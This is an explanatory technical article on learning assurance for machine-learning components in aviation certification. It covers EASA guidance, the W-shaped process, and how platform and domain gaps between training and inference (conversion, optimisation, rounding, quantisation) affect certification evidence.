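# Learning assurance and the gap between training and inference environments in safety certification

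## Safety certification, learned software and the documents that govern it

Learning assurance is the planned work a developer does to show that a machine-learning component is fit for a safety-related system. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed the term for aviation, where learning assurance is meant to extend older methods for conventional software and electronics. Engineers train and test a learned component on development computers, using recorded or simulated data. The component then runs on different hardware, in weather, light and traffic that the data may not cover. A regulator has to judge how much of the development evidence still holds on the new hardware and in the new conditions.

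### Certification of a conventional aircraft system

Before a new aircraft type enters service, its manufacturer must show a regulator that the design meets the airworthiness requirements. For the aircraft's systems, this starts with a safety assessment, in which engineers list the aircraft's functions, identify how each could fail, and classify the consequences as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. On a large airliner, a catastrophic failure condition must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

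Such figures suit parts that wear out, but no failure rate describes a design mistake, because a wrong line of code gives the wrong result every time the triggering input arrives. Aviation deals with design mistakes through development assurance, a disciplined process thorough enough to justify confidence that engineers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and code. The development assurance level (DAL) sets how thorough the process must be. A function whose failure could be catastrophic calls for level A, a hazardous one for B, a major one for C and a minor one for D, while E applies where failure has no effect on safety. Each piece of software or hardware has its own item level (IDAL), which can be lower than the function's level if independent parts back each other up.

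Most developers follow industry standards. SAE International publishes ARP4754B for aircraft and their systems. The US organisation RTCA publishes DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes equivalents. These standards are not law, but regulators recognise them as acceptable means of compliance, which are approved ways, though not the only ways, to meet a binding rule.

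Under these standards, every requirement must be traceable. A system requirement might be that the crew receive a warning below a selected altitude. Engineers refine it into a software requirement that specifies the altitude comparison and the timing, then into a detailed design, and then into a few lines of code. They write tests against the requirements at each level. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

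DO-178C also requires structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have run. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

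### How a neural network acquires its behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds offsets *b* and applies a function φ, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The output, φ(*Wx* + *b*), becomes the input of the next layer. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights.

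Training sets the network's weights. Aviation guidance mainly covers supervised learning, in which each training example has a label giving the right answer. In the visual landing system that EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied, the input is a camera image and the label describes where the runway is. In the forward pass, the computer runs the example through the network to get a prediction. A loss function then turns the difference between prediction and label into a single number. In the backward pass, the computer works layer by layer from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that number. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the number.

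For example, suppose a network has one weight, *w*, and predicts *wx*. If *w* = 3, *x* = 2 and the label is 10, the forward pass gives 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2(*wx* − 10)*x* = −16. With a step size of 0.1, the backward pass moves *w* from 3 to 4.6. The next prediction is 9.2, and the error falls to 0.64. Real training repeats this over many examples and up to billions of weights.

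In offline learning, engineers finish training the model and freeze its weights before the component enters service. In operation, the component runs only the forward pass, which is called inference. A system that kept adjusting its weights in flight would be learning online, and EASA does not accept such applications at this stage. The result of learning is the trained model, and the hardware and software used to produce it form the training environment. Engineers then convert and compile the trained model into an inference model for the inference environment, the computer that will run it in service.

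Developers divide their data into three sets because a good score on familiar examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, and the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as the number of layers or the step size. If a team tries fifty versions and keeps the best, part of that version's validation score is luck, so the team needs a test set that played no part in any choice. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two, though it would consider some overlap where criticality is low. Using a validation set is neither validation nor verification in the sense of ARP4754B, where validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones and verification means checking that the product meets them.

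### Where the established method stops working

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), analyzed gaps in the existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that those standards are based on the assumptions that people design the software for other people to read and audit, and that source code traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, an algorithm produces the detailed design from data. People cannot readily understand the result, and it does not trace directly to the function's purpose.

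Even in the one-weight network, training moved the weight to 4.6, but no requirement specifies that value, so a reviewer has no basis for calling 4.7 a mistake. Engineers cannot break down the requirement to find a runway in an image into rules about individual pixels. If they could, they could write the rules and do without training. EASA (2026) made this point more cautiously in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, writing that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from one level to the next, as developers of conventional systems do.

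Structural coverage fails in a different way. The program that runs a network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add. Processing a single image executes every statement, and the thousands of values in a typical layer will usually produce both outcomes of any decision in the code, such as whether a value is negative. One test can therefore reach full coverage without revealing anything about how the network handles a second image. An untrained network with random weights would get the same coverage score.

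Much of the old framework still applies. Engineers can still use DO-178C to show that the program carries out the specified arithmetic, and the system-level safety assessment is unchanged. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or neither. The gap lies between the system requirement and the weights, and regulators have also found it in the rules for small aircraft. In *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the UK CAA judged the current certification specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for such systems. A special condition is an extra requirement for a design feature that the ordinary specifications did not foresee.

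### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) is the agency's fullest guidance in final form. EASA defines learning assurance as all the "planned and systematic actions" that substantiate, at an adequate level of confidence, that developers have identified and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. These actions also substantiate that the component performs adequately on unseen data (generalisation) and continues to do so under adverse conditions (robustness).

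The phrase "at a specified level of performance" departs from conventional software assurance, in which a function that gives a wrong answer to a valid input has a defect that someone must correct or justify leaving. A learned runway detector will miss some runways, and the developer has to show that it misses few enough. SAE International and EUROCAE call safety in machine learning synonymous with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of some error.

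EASA applies the definition to an ML constituent, a unit made up of one or more models and the processing of their inputs and outputs. Since nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, the developer traces the data instead. The developer uses the requirements to describe the operating conditions, uses that description to decide which data to collect, and tests the model on separate data to see whether training succeeded. The argument therefore depends less on reading the design and more on the quality of the data and the tests.

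Conventional development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up again through testing. EASA adapts it into a W, with one descent to training and a second to implementation:

1. Engineers capture the requirements for the ML constituent, including those for safety, security and interfaces. They define the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges of conditions within which the constituent is designed to work, and set data quality requirements for matters such as origin, accuracy and labelling. Subject-matter experts review the ODD for correctness and completeness.
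2. Data management follows. The team collects data to match the ODD, labels and cleans them, and allocates them to the three sets. Each operation has to be reproducible and traceable to the source data. The team also looks for errors from sensors, for instance a bias that arises because the development camera differs from the one in service.
3. Before formal training, the team settles the model's architecture, the learning algorithm, the loss function, the starting values of the weights and the training environment. It sets acceptable levels for performance and stability, and proposes a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model may do on new data.
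4. The team trains the model on the training set, evaluates it on the validation set, changes the settings and repeats until performance is good enough. It keeps the training curves and provides evidence that the process is reproducible.
5. The test set now comes into use, to verify the trained model. Engineers also examine how the model responds to sensor noise, to rare combinations of conditions and to inputs from outside the ODD.
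6. In implementation, engineers convert the frozen model, optimise it for the target hardware and build it into software or electronics. Conventional software and hardware assurance applies to the building.
7. Engineers run the test set again, on the inference model, and explain any difference from the earlier results. They then integrate the model with its target platform and with the sensors and other equipment around it.
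8. A further check, which EASA calls "verification of verification", establishes whether the earlier work was complete. It includes a second look at the ODD and at how well the test set covers it.
9. The team verifies the requirements on the constituent within the full system, by conventional methods.

In practice, teams do not always move through the W in order. After a poor result at step 5, the team returns to the data or the training settings. Once it has used the test results to improve the model, the test set may no longer be independent, and EASA warns that the team may then need a new one. This adds considerable cost when test data are expensive, as with images from real approaches in bad weather. EASA also concedes that accepted ways of meeting some objectives do not yet exist for the most critical applications, and it excludes the highest assurance levels for now.

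### The documents and their legal standing

No binding aviation rule in Europe yet prescribes learning assurance. The European Commission adopts binding rules, usually after EASA sends it a formal proposal, called an opinion. EASA adopts the more detailed specifications and the acceptable means of compliance through a decision. Before issuing an opinion or a decision, it normally publishes a draft for comment, called a Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA). The concept papers are not part of this process. EASA describes Issue 2 as usable objectives, not definitive guidance, although it may refer to the material in an individual certification project.

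Rulemaking task RMT.0742 is meant to turn the guidance into rules. According to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 2 and responds to the EU's AI Act. The first draft, NPA 2025-07, contains general specifications for all of aviation, and a second proposal will adapt the rules for fields such as airworthiness and air traffic management. The documents divide AI into three levels: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with a person, and Level 3 is advanced automation.

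| Document | Date | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA and Daedalean, two reports on design assurance for neural networks | 2020 and 2021 | Research reports without legal force |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 1 (Level 1) | December 2021 | Non-binding guidance, since developed further in Issue 2 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 (Levels 1 and 2) | March 2024 | Non-binding guidance and the basis for rulemaking |
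| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | 2024 | Statement of strategy, not a rule |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Draft specifications, not yet adopted |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (adds Level 3) | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EUROCAE and SAE, ED-324/ARP6983 | Target 31 December 2026 | Unpublished draft of an industry standard |

Both the rules and the standard are running late. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) planned consultation on the second proposal for the first quarter of 2026, an opinion later that year and Commission rules in 2027. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the second proposal was still to come. The opinion has to wait for that consultation. The comment period for NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.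 The general specifications need no opinion, and EASA plans to adopt them by its own decision in 2027.

ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983, would give developers a detailed process to follow. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE were then aiming for publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and puts the supporting information and use cases at June 2027. The first issue will cover only supervised models with frozen weights. After publication, the standard will be voluntary until regulators recognise it as a means of compliance, so for now a European applicant works from Issue 2 and agrees the details with EASA project by project.

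## Two ways the setting of training differs from the setting of use

When a learned component enters service, both its computer and its surroundings change. Writers on certification use the word "environment" for both, although the two changes require different evidence. Engineers can check a change of computer by comparing the component's outputs for the same images on the old and new machines. This comparison does not test how the component performs in weather that the images do not show.

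### The computing platform

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, use "environment" for a computing platform. Their work is the second EASA–Daedalean report, from a project that ended in May 2021, and the 2024 version adds an appendix. They treat the training environment, which they call the learning environment, and the inference environment as two stacks of hardware and software that need different abilities:

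| Ability | Training environment | Inference environment |
|---|---|---|
| Data throughput | Large | Small, in real time |
| Forward pass | Yes | Yes |
| Backward pass | Yes | No |
| Producing performance metrics | Yes | No |
| Running safety-critical applications | No | Yes |
| Running in real time | No | Yes |
| Accelerator chips | Varied | Custom |

No row concerns weather, light or traffic. Both platforms can run a forward pass, so engineers can give them the same image and compare the results.

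Cima and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible in principle, that one platform will serve for both training a model and running it on board an aircraft. For training, developers want clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) and flexible software such as TensorFlow, a framework that had more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021. An aircraft computer has to meet strict time limits and come with certification evidence. The report's example is a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. By a rough calculation, processing six 12-megapixel images a second can require about ten trillion operations per second. General-purpose processors with certification evidence were too slow for that, and GPU makers keep much of their chip and driver design secret. The model therefore has to move to a different platform. This may introduce a platform gap, which is a difference in behaviour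 between the trained model and the inference model on the same input.

### The operating conditions

The setting of use also includes all the conditions the component operates in. US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function "under all foreseeable operating conditions". For the traffic detector, Cima and colleagues list daytime flight in good visibility, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the aircraft rolled by up to 60 degrees either way. The sun's position matters because it changes the image. The list also includes an operating temperature range of −15 to +55 °C, which matters mainly for the electronics.

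A domain gap is any difference between the conditions represented in the development data and those met in service. If a team recorded all its images at midday in summer, there would be a domain gap on a January morning flight, even if the aircraft carried the computer that trained the model. If the team replays a midday image on the flight computer, any difference from the training computer's output comes from the platform.

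### Early statements of the two concerns

Aviation publications had raised both concerns by mid-2020. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020) is the final report of a project by members of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, including Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. It discusses the conditions of use several times. For example, its advice on system inputs is to consider "differences in data between the training versus operational environment", and its list of failure modes includes distributional shift, in which a system does not recognise that its surroundings differ from those in training. AVSI based that list partly on work by AI safety researchers. In both passages, "environment" means the surrounding conditions, not the computers.

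AVSI addressed the platform with a test in which developers were to run a separate, reserved set of verification data on the finished code in the target hardware. It left the conversion of the model into code out of scope because it considered this a matter for DO-178C and DO-254. The test could detect that something had gone wrong, but AVSI did not examine how a model might change during conversion.

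*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., March 2021) makes a similar distinction. The paper was written for DEEL, a French and Canadian research programme, with contributors from the aviation, rail and car industries. It says a team that verifies a model before implementation should show that the results still hold afterwards. It lists several possible problems, including incorrectly represented weights, too little memory and reduced arithmetic precision, but it too leaves implementation to existing standards. The paper gives far more attention to the conditions of use, and warns that probabilities measured on a dataset cannot serve directly as safety indicators because the dataset is not the real environment.

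The joint industry committee's first report followed soon afterwards. SAE International issued it as AIR6988 on 30 April 2021, and EUROCAE issued it as ER-022. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, credits this report and the AVSI report with documenting the main concerns. The paper's own list includes the two gaps separately. "Deployment divergence" covers discrepancies between the training computers and the embedded ones, and "robustness and generalization" covers unusual cases and data unlike the training data.

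The first report from the EASA–Daedalean project, published in March 2020, dealt with performance on new data and mostly left out the computing platform, which a later report covered in its own chapter.

### Splitting the error into three terms

Two quantities from statistics show how the gaps add up. Delseny and colleagues call them the risk, which is a model's average error over all the inputs it could receive, and the empirical risk, which is its average error on a particular dataset.

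- *f* is the trained model, and *g* is the inference model on its operational platform.
- *T* stands for the conditions that the test data came from, and *S* for the conditions in service. Each includes how often every kind of situation occurs.
- *R*(*f*, *T*) is the true average error of model *f* in conditions *T*. *R*(*f*, *S*) and *R*(*g*, *S*) follow the same pattern.
- *M*(*f*) is the error of *f* that the team measured on its test set.

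The difference between the error in service and the error on the test set is then:

*R*(*g*, *S*) − *M*(*f*) = [*R*(*g*, *S*) − *R*(*f*, *S*)] + [*R*(*f*, *S*) − *R*(*f*, *T*)] + [*R*(*f*, *T*) − *M*(*f*)]

The brackets contain, in order, the platform term, the domain term and the sampling term. The equation holds for any models and any conditions because *R*(*f*, *S*) and *R*(*f*, *T*) are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel.

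Here is an example with invented numbers. A runway detector misses the runway in 40 of 2,000 test images, so *M*(*f*) is 2.0%. Suppose the trained model's true error is 2.3% in the test conditions and 3.5% in service, and the inference model's error in service is 3.9%.

| Term | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 3.9 − 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Domain | 3.5 − 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Sampling | 2.3 − 2.0 | 0.3 |
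| Total | 3.9 − 2.0 | 1.9 |

The detector misses almost twice as many runways in service as in the test. The team knows only one of the four error rates, the 2.0%.

The team can also run the test set on the flight computer, but that may not reveal the whole platform term. Suppose the inference model's true error in the test conditions is 2.4%. The new platform then adds 0.1 points in those conditions and 0.4 in service. The other 0.3 points arise only when the new platform and the new conditions occur together, so testing on images from the old conditions cannot reveal them. They belong to the platform term only by convention. If the team compared the two models in the test conditions instead, they would belong to the domain term.

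Cima and colleagues propose measuring the inference model's error on the inference platform and basing the performance guarantee on that instead of on the trained model's score. This removes the platform term from the calculation. If the inference model misses 42 of the 2,000 images, its measured error is 2.1%, and adding a sampling term of 0.3 points and a domain term of 1.5 points gives the 3.9% in service. The measurement is difficult in practice because a flight computer has low data throughput and is not designed to score large datasets.

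All these figures are averages, which can hide a platform gap. If the inference model finds ten runways the trained model missed, but misses ten others the trained model found, the platform term is zero, even though the safety assessment may depend on which ten it now misses.

The figures are also error rates per input, while safety targets are usually failure rates per hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour. In the countryside, where it meets one obstacle an hour, it fails 0.001 times an hour, a sixtyfold difference with the same error rate per obstacle.

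### The argument that carries test evidence into service

An applicant for certification has to argue from *M*(*f*), which the team has measured, to *R*(*g*, *S*), which it cannot measure before service begins. The argument has four premises:

1. The function that runs on the operational platform is the same as the function the team tested, exactly or within a stated tolerance.
2. The test data represent the ODD.
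3. The sample is large enough for the measured error to be close to the true error in the test conditions.
4. Operation stays inside the ODD, or something notices the departure in time to act.

If the implemented function is different, the tests were run on a model that is not on the aircraft, and collecting more images does not help. The team may also have studied how the trained model responds to noise, or proved mathematical properties of it, and those results may not hold for the implemented model either. How similar the two models must be depends on what the team wants to claim. Cima and colleagues rank the degrees of similarity from strongest to weakest. If both models give identical outputs on every input, every property of the trained model carries over. If the outputs always differ by less than a small amount ε, a claim about accuracy carries over with a margin that depends on ε.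 If the outputs agree only on average, they may still differ greatly on a rare input, and calculating the average requires knowing the conditions of service.

If the data do not represent the ODD, the measured error may be precise, but it describes the wrong conditions. More data of the same kind will shrink the sampling term but not the domain term. Data that include every condition in the ODD can still be unrepresentative if the proportions differ from those in use. In another invented example, a detector misses 1% of aircraft when the sun is high and 6% when it is low. It misses 1.5% on a test set in which a tenth of the images have a low sun, but 3.5% for an operator that flies half its hours with a low sun, even though the operator never leaves the ODD.

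If the sample is too small, a good score may be luck. One miss in 50 images and 40 misses in 2,000 both give a measured error of 2%, but a model with a true error of 6% would miss at most one image in 50 about one time in five. A large sample can also mislead, because 2,000 consecutive video frames from a single approach contain much less information than 2,000 images from separate approaches.

If the aircraft leaves the ODD, the test evidence no longer applies, and the network's output may not show it. A network will process any image of the right size, including one of a snowstorm when its training data contained none. Delseny and colleagues treat operating conditions that are inconsistent with training as a fault that the wider system has to handle, for instance with a monitor that compares live inputs with the development data. Detection is only useful if a pilot or a simpler system can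 take over.

The component can be unsafe even if all four premises hold, because the premises assume that the labels are correct. Delseny and colleagues point out that a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, a person going on foot, excludes people in wheelchairs. If labellers followed that definition, a detector that ignored wheelchair users could score perfectly in the test and keep that score in service. The error would come from the requirements rather than from either of the two gaps.

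### Cases that test the distinction

Most changes clearly belong to one of the two categories. Some are hard to classify because it is unclear what counts as the input, or because the effects of a change of platform depend on the conditions.

Replacing an aircraft's camera creates a domain gap rather than a change of platform, because it changes the pixels that a given scene produces. The camera is hardware, but the model does not run on it, so the trained model and the inference model agree as well as they did before when given the same pixels. The team needs test images from the new camera. The stored images came from the old one, so running them on the flight computer will give the old score however poor the new camera is. AVSI listed the amount of retraining that a changed sensor requires among its basic certification questions. It also noted that a scratched lens or poor calibration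 can reduce performance and that sensors may degrade with age, so a domain gap can open without anyone replacing a part.

A different image-resizing routine is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what counts as the input. Suppose the development software shrinks each image by averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels, while the flight software keeps only the first of each pair. The development routine turns a row with brightness values 10, 200, 10, 200 into 105, 105, and the flight routine turns it into 10, 10. Fine white stripes on a dark runway come out grey in development and almost black in flight. If the input is the shrunken image, the network computes the same function on unfamiliar images, which would be a domain gap. If the input is the original camera image, the same input now gives a different output, which is a platform gap.

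EASA's concept of the ML constituent favours the second reading, because the constituent includes the processing of inputs. Engineers should therefore start the comparison with the original camera image. A test that loads images already shrunk on the development computer would bypass the flight routine and miss the fault. Conventional software testing could miss it too, because both routines halve the width of the image and so pass unless the requirement specifies the method. Conventional software also prepares the images in the traffic detector that Cima and colleagues describe. It masks out parts of the aircraft, adjusts the colour values and cuts each picture into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A mismatch in any of these steps would raise the same question.

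A model trained in a simulator has a domain gap because rendered images differ from real ones. If the test images also come from the simulator, the domain term includes the whole difference between simulation and reality. AVSI therefore wants developers to qualify a simulator across the full range of foreseeable conditions. If the test images come from real flights that represent the ODD, training in simulation adds nothing to the domain term, because any harm from unrealistic training already raises the measured error.

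Simulation can also hide the effects of the platform. A simulated aircraft can wait for the network to finish its calculation, but a real one keeps moving. If the network's output steers the aircraft and arrives late, the next image differs from the one in the simulation, so a difference in computing speed also changes the model's inputs.

Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers at lower precision so that it runs faster, can link the two gaps even more closely. In one common method, engineers run sample data through the trained model, record the range of values inside it, and use that range to set the quantisation scale. Suppose the sample contains only midday images and the largest value in one layer is 6, so the engineers set the scale from 0 to 6. In service, an image with a low sun produces a 9. The trained model would use the 9, but the inference model cuts it to 6. The same input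 gives different results on the two platforms, so this is a platform gap, but its cause is a sample that did not represent the ODD.

The two models may agree almost perfectly on midday test images, which is one way the extra 0.3 points in the runway example could arise. The premise that the function is the same then depends on the data as well as the software. The team has to choose the sample for the settings as carefully as it chooses the test set, and compare the two models on images from the edges of the ODD.

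## How a trained model changes when it is moved to the operating hardware

A runway detector that has passed its tests on the training computer consists of a file of weights and a graph, which sets out the operations and how data flow between them. It must still be turned into a program that a flight computer can run. On the training computer, the training framework carries out the operations through several layers of libraries and drivers. Cima and colleagues therefore distinguish the mathematical function that a graph defines from its implementations. The function has one exact output for each image, and every implementation, including the one on the training computer, only approximates it. If the training and flight computers produce different outputs, the error can be in either one.

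Before a trained model runs on the flight computer, engineers freeze its weights, remove the parts that only training needs, convert the model to another format, simplify its graph and compile it. They may also delete some weights and store the rest at lower precision. Some of these steps should preserve exactly the function the model computes, while others deliberately change it to save time and memory.

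### Freezing the weights and leaving training mode

Freezing turns the weights from variables into constants. The arithmetic stays the same, but the team can still export the wrong weights, because a long training run saves many versions. If the team tests the version with the best validation score and then exports the last one, the aircraft gets an untested model.

Good records guard against changes to a trained model when it is moved to the operating hardware. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, list what a developer should keep to make a training run reproducible, including the initial weights, the random seeds and the versions of the training hardware and software. They argue that certification needs only the architecture, settings and weights to rebuild the model, and the test data to check it. The check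 has to include running the model on the flight computer, because the same weights can give different outputs there.

Engineers must also switch the model from training mode to inference mode, since some operations behave differently in the two. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen values in a layer to zero during training so that the network depends less on any single value, but it has no effect in inference mode. If engineers leave dropout on by mistake, the detector can produce different outputs for the same image.

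Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer, is easier to get wrong. It replaces a value *x* with

*y* = *c*(*x* − *m*)/√(*v* + *e*) + *h*

where *m* is a mean, *v* is a variance, *c* and *h* are learned numbers, and *e* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, *m* and *v* come from the batch of images that the computer is processing. In service, the model uses fixed averages from the training run.

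Suppose a layer produces one value per image and engineers leave the operation in training mode. The flight computer processes one image at a time, so the batch mean *m* equals the value *x*. Then *x* − *m* is always zero, and the output is *h* for every image. Any test would expose this fault. Slightly outdated averages in an export would be harder to notice, because the model would still find most runways.

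### Translating the model into another format

The tools for the flight computer usually cannot read the training framework's own files, so engineers export the model to a neutral format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which has standard definitions for operators and data types. Each operation is translated twice, from the training framework to ONNX and from ONNX to the target. Cima and colleagues warn that the operations at either end may differ in how they treat the edges of an image, what a setting or its default means, or which input encoding they expect.

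A convolution slides a small filter across the image and needs extra values where the filter overhangs the border, but frameworks can add these values in different places. Suppose a row has four pixels, 1, 2, 3, 4, and a filter adds three neighbours and moves two places at a time. TensorFlow's "same" setting adds one zero on the right, so the filter covers 1, 2, 3 and then 3, 4, 0, and the outputs are 6 and 7. In PyTorch, another common training framework, a padding setting of 1 adds a zero at each end, so the filter covers 0, 1, 2 and then 2, 3, 4, and the outputs are 3 and 9. Both versions produce two numbers, so checking the size of the output would not reveal the difference.

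Mismatched defaults can do similar damage. Batch normalisation, which a network may use in dozens of layers, adds a small constant *e* to the variance. Its default is 0.00001 in PyTorch and 0.001 in Keras. If a converter loses PyTorch's value and the target uses 0.001 instead, then where the variance is 0.01, the divisor rises from about 0.1000 to 0.1049 and the normalised value shrinks by almost 5%.

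*DeltaNN* (2023), an early study of how often conversion goes wrong, tested 36 conversions between frameworks, using three image recognition models and 5,500 images. Eleven conversions crashed, 15 ran but changed the labels that the model gave to images, and ten ran without changing any labels. In the worst case, the labels changed for 100% of the images.

A converted model that crashes or changes every label is unlikely to reach an aircraft. A conversion that changes a few labels in a thousand is more dangerous because a short trial could miss it. The rates apply to the converters and models of that time, so they are a poor guide to how often a current tool would fail on a runway detector.

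In *FetaFix*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) investigated the causes of 15 faulty conversions and built a tool to find and repair them. The tool, originally named Fix-Con, covers faults in image preparation, input dimensions, weights, settings and graph structure. It repaired 462 of 755 candidate faults, so automatic repair is useful, but the other 293 still needed an explanation.

### Simplifying the graph

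Once the model is in a common format, an optimiser rewrites the graph so that it runs faster. One method is constant folding, which calculates fixed expressions in advance and stores the results. For example, it replaces 20 × 3 × 2 with 120. The development computer does this arithmetic once, in its own precision, and the flight computer uses the stored result.

Operator fusion combines neighbouring operations so that the computer does not have to store the values between them. For example, a convolution and the batch normalisation after it can become a single convolution with new weights. Suppose the convolution multiplies by 2 and adds 1, and the normalisation subtracts 3, divides by 4, multiplies by 2 and adds 1. The convolution turns an input of 5 into 11, and the normalisation turns 11 into 5. The fused operation has a weight of 2 × 2/4 = 1 and an offset of 2 × (1 − 3)/4 + 1 = 0, so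 it also turns 5 into 5. The two versions agree for every input in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer they round at different points, so the last digits may differ.

Cima and colleagues expected that it might be easy to prove that fusion and folding leave the model unchanged. Such a proof covers the mathematical rule, but a programmer still has to implement the rule correctly. In *OODTE*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested a widely used implementation, the ONNX Optimizer, on 130 public models. They ran the original and optimised versions of each model on the same data and compared the results. When the results differed, they applied the optimiser's 47 rewriting passes one at a time until they found the one responsible.

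Louloudakis and Rajan tested the ONNX Optimizer on 130 models in *DiTOX Fault Detection and Localization in the ONNX Optimizer* (2026), which they presented at a compiler conference that January. The optimiser changed the outputs of 34 models, or 26%. It crashed or produced an invalid model for 12 model instances. The output changes affected 30% of the classification models and 16.6% of those that detect objects or label regions of an image, while text models were mostly unaffected. The researchers traced the problems to 15 bugs, 14 of them previously unknown, including references to the wrong value and mismatched inputs and outputs.

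These percentages are the share of models with a discrepancy, not error rates across images, and some of the changes may have been small. They are still striking because the optimiser's default passes only fuse operations and remove redundant ones, which in principle should not alter results beyond rounding. The optimiser's existing tests mainly used toy models, which may explain why the bugs remained in such a popular tool.

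### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Even a correct conversion can change the output slightly, because computers round. Most networks train with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart. This makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions:

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
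- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, −100,000,000 + 1 should give −99,999,999. The format can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −100,000,000, losing the 1.

Values inside a network are usually small, and so are the rounding errors. If every running total stays below 1 in size, each addition is off by at most 0.00000003, and a thousand additions by at most 0.00003. Later layers can enlarge or shrink these errors, which affect the decision only when a score is close to a threshold. For example, if a detector reports a runway at scores above 0.5, one computer might calculate 0.50001 and report it, while another calculates 0.49999 and does not.

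A convolution consists of many such sums and can be calculated in several ways. The simplest program multiplies each pixel under the filter by its weight and adds the products one by one. GPUs split the work among thousands of parallel units and then combine their partial sums. Some algorithms also rearrange the formula. Winograd's method, for instance, first adds and subtracts pixels and weights, so that it needs only four multiplications instead of six to calculate two neighbouring outputs of a three-weight filter. This creates intermediate values that the simple program doesn't calculate, and they are rounded too.

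NVIDIA's cuDNN library can search for the fastest convolution algorithm for a given input size. The result depends on the chip, the data and the neighbouring operations, so the training computer and the flight computer will often use different algorithms. If the search runs each time the system starts, small variations in timing could even cause the same computer to use a different algorithm after a restart. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the algorithm when they build the software, but this ties the program to one hardware configuration.

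The same algorithm may also give different results from run to run on parallel hardware. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (Geyer, Freitag and colleagues, 2024) explains that parallel computation does not guarantee the order of operations. Durand and colleagues limit their certification argument to models that always give the same output for the same input. A frozen network meets that condition as a mathematical function, but its implementation on a GPU may not.

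The experiments in *DeltaNN* suggest that these effects rarely change a classification. Running the models on four GPU devices and at different levels of compiler optimisation changed no labels. Zero changes in 5,500 independent images is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 1,800. Comparing labels also misses small changes in the scores, which matter more when the network outputs a position, as in a landing system, than when it outputs a category.

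### Storing numbers with fewer bits

Quantisation changes the numbers much more than reordering additions does. It usually replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory and need simpler circuits. Some flight hardware has little or no support for floating-point arithmetic, so engineers may have to quantise the model.

With *n* bits and a range from *a* to *b*, the step between neighbouring levels is

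*s* = (*b* − *a*)/(2ⁿ − 1)

The computer stores a number *x* as the integer *Q* = round(*x*/*s*) − *z*, where *s* is the step size and *z* shifts the range to fit the available integers, and recovers an approximation of *x* as *s*(*Q* + *z*). For 8 bits and a range from −1 to 1, the step is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and *z* is zero. A weight of 0.5 is 63.75 steps, so the computer stores it as 64 and recovers 0.50196. The error is about 0.002, a quarter of a step. The largest possible error for a weight within the range is half a step, 1/255 or about 0.0039.

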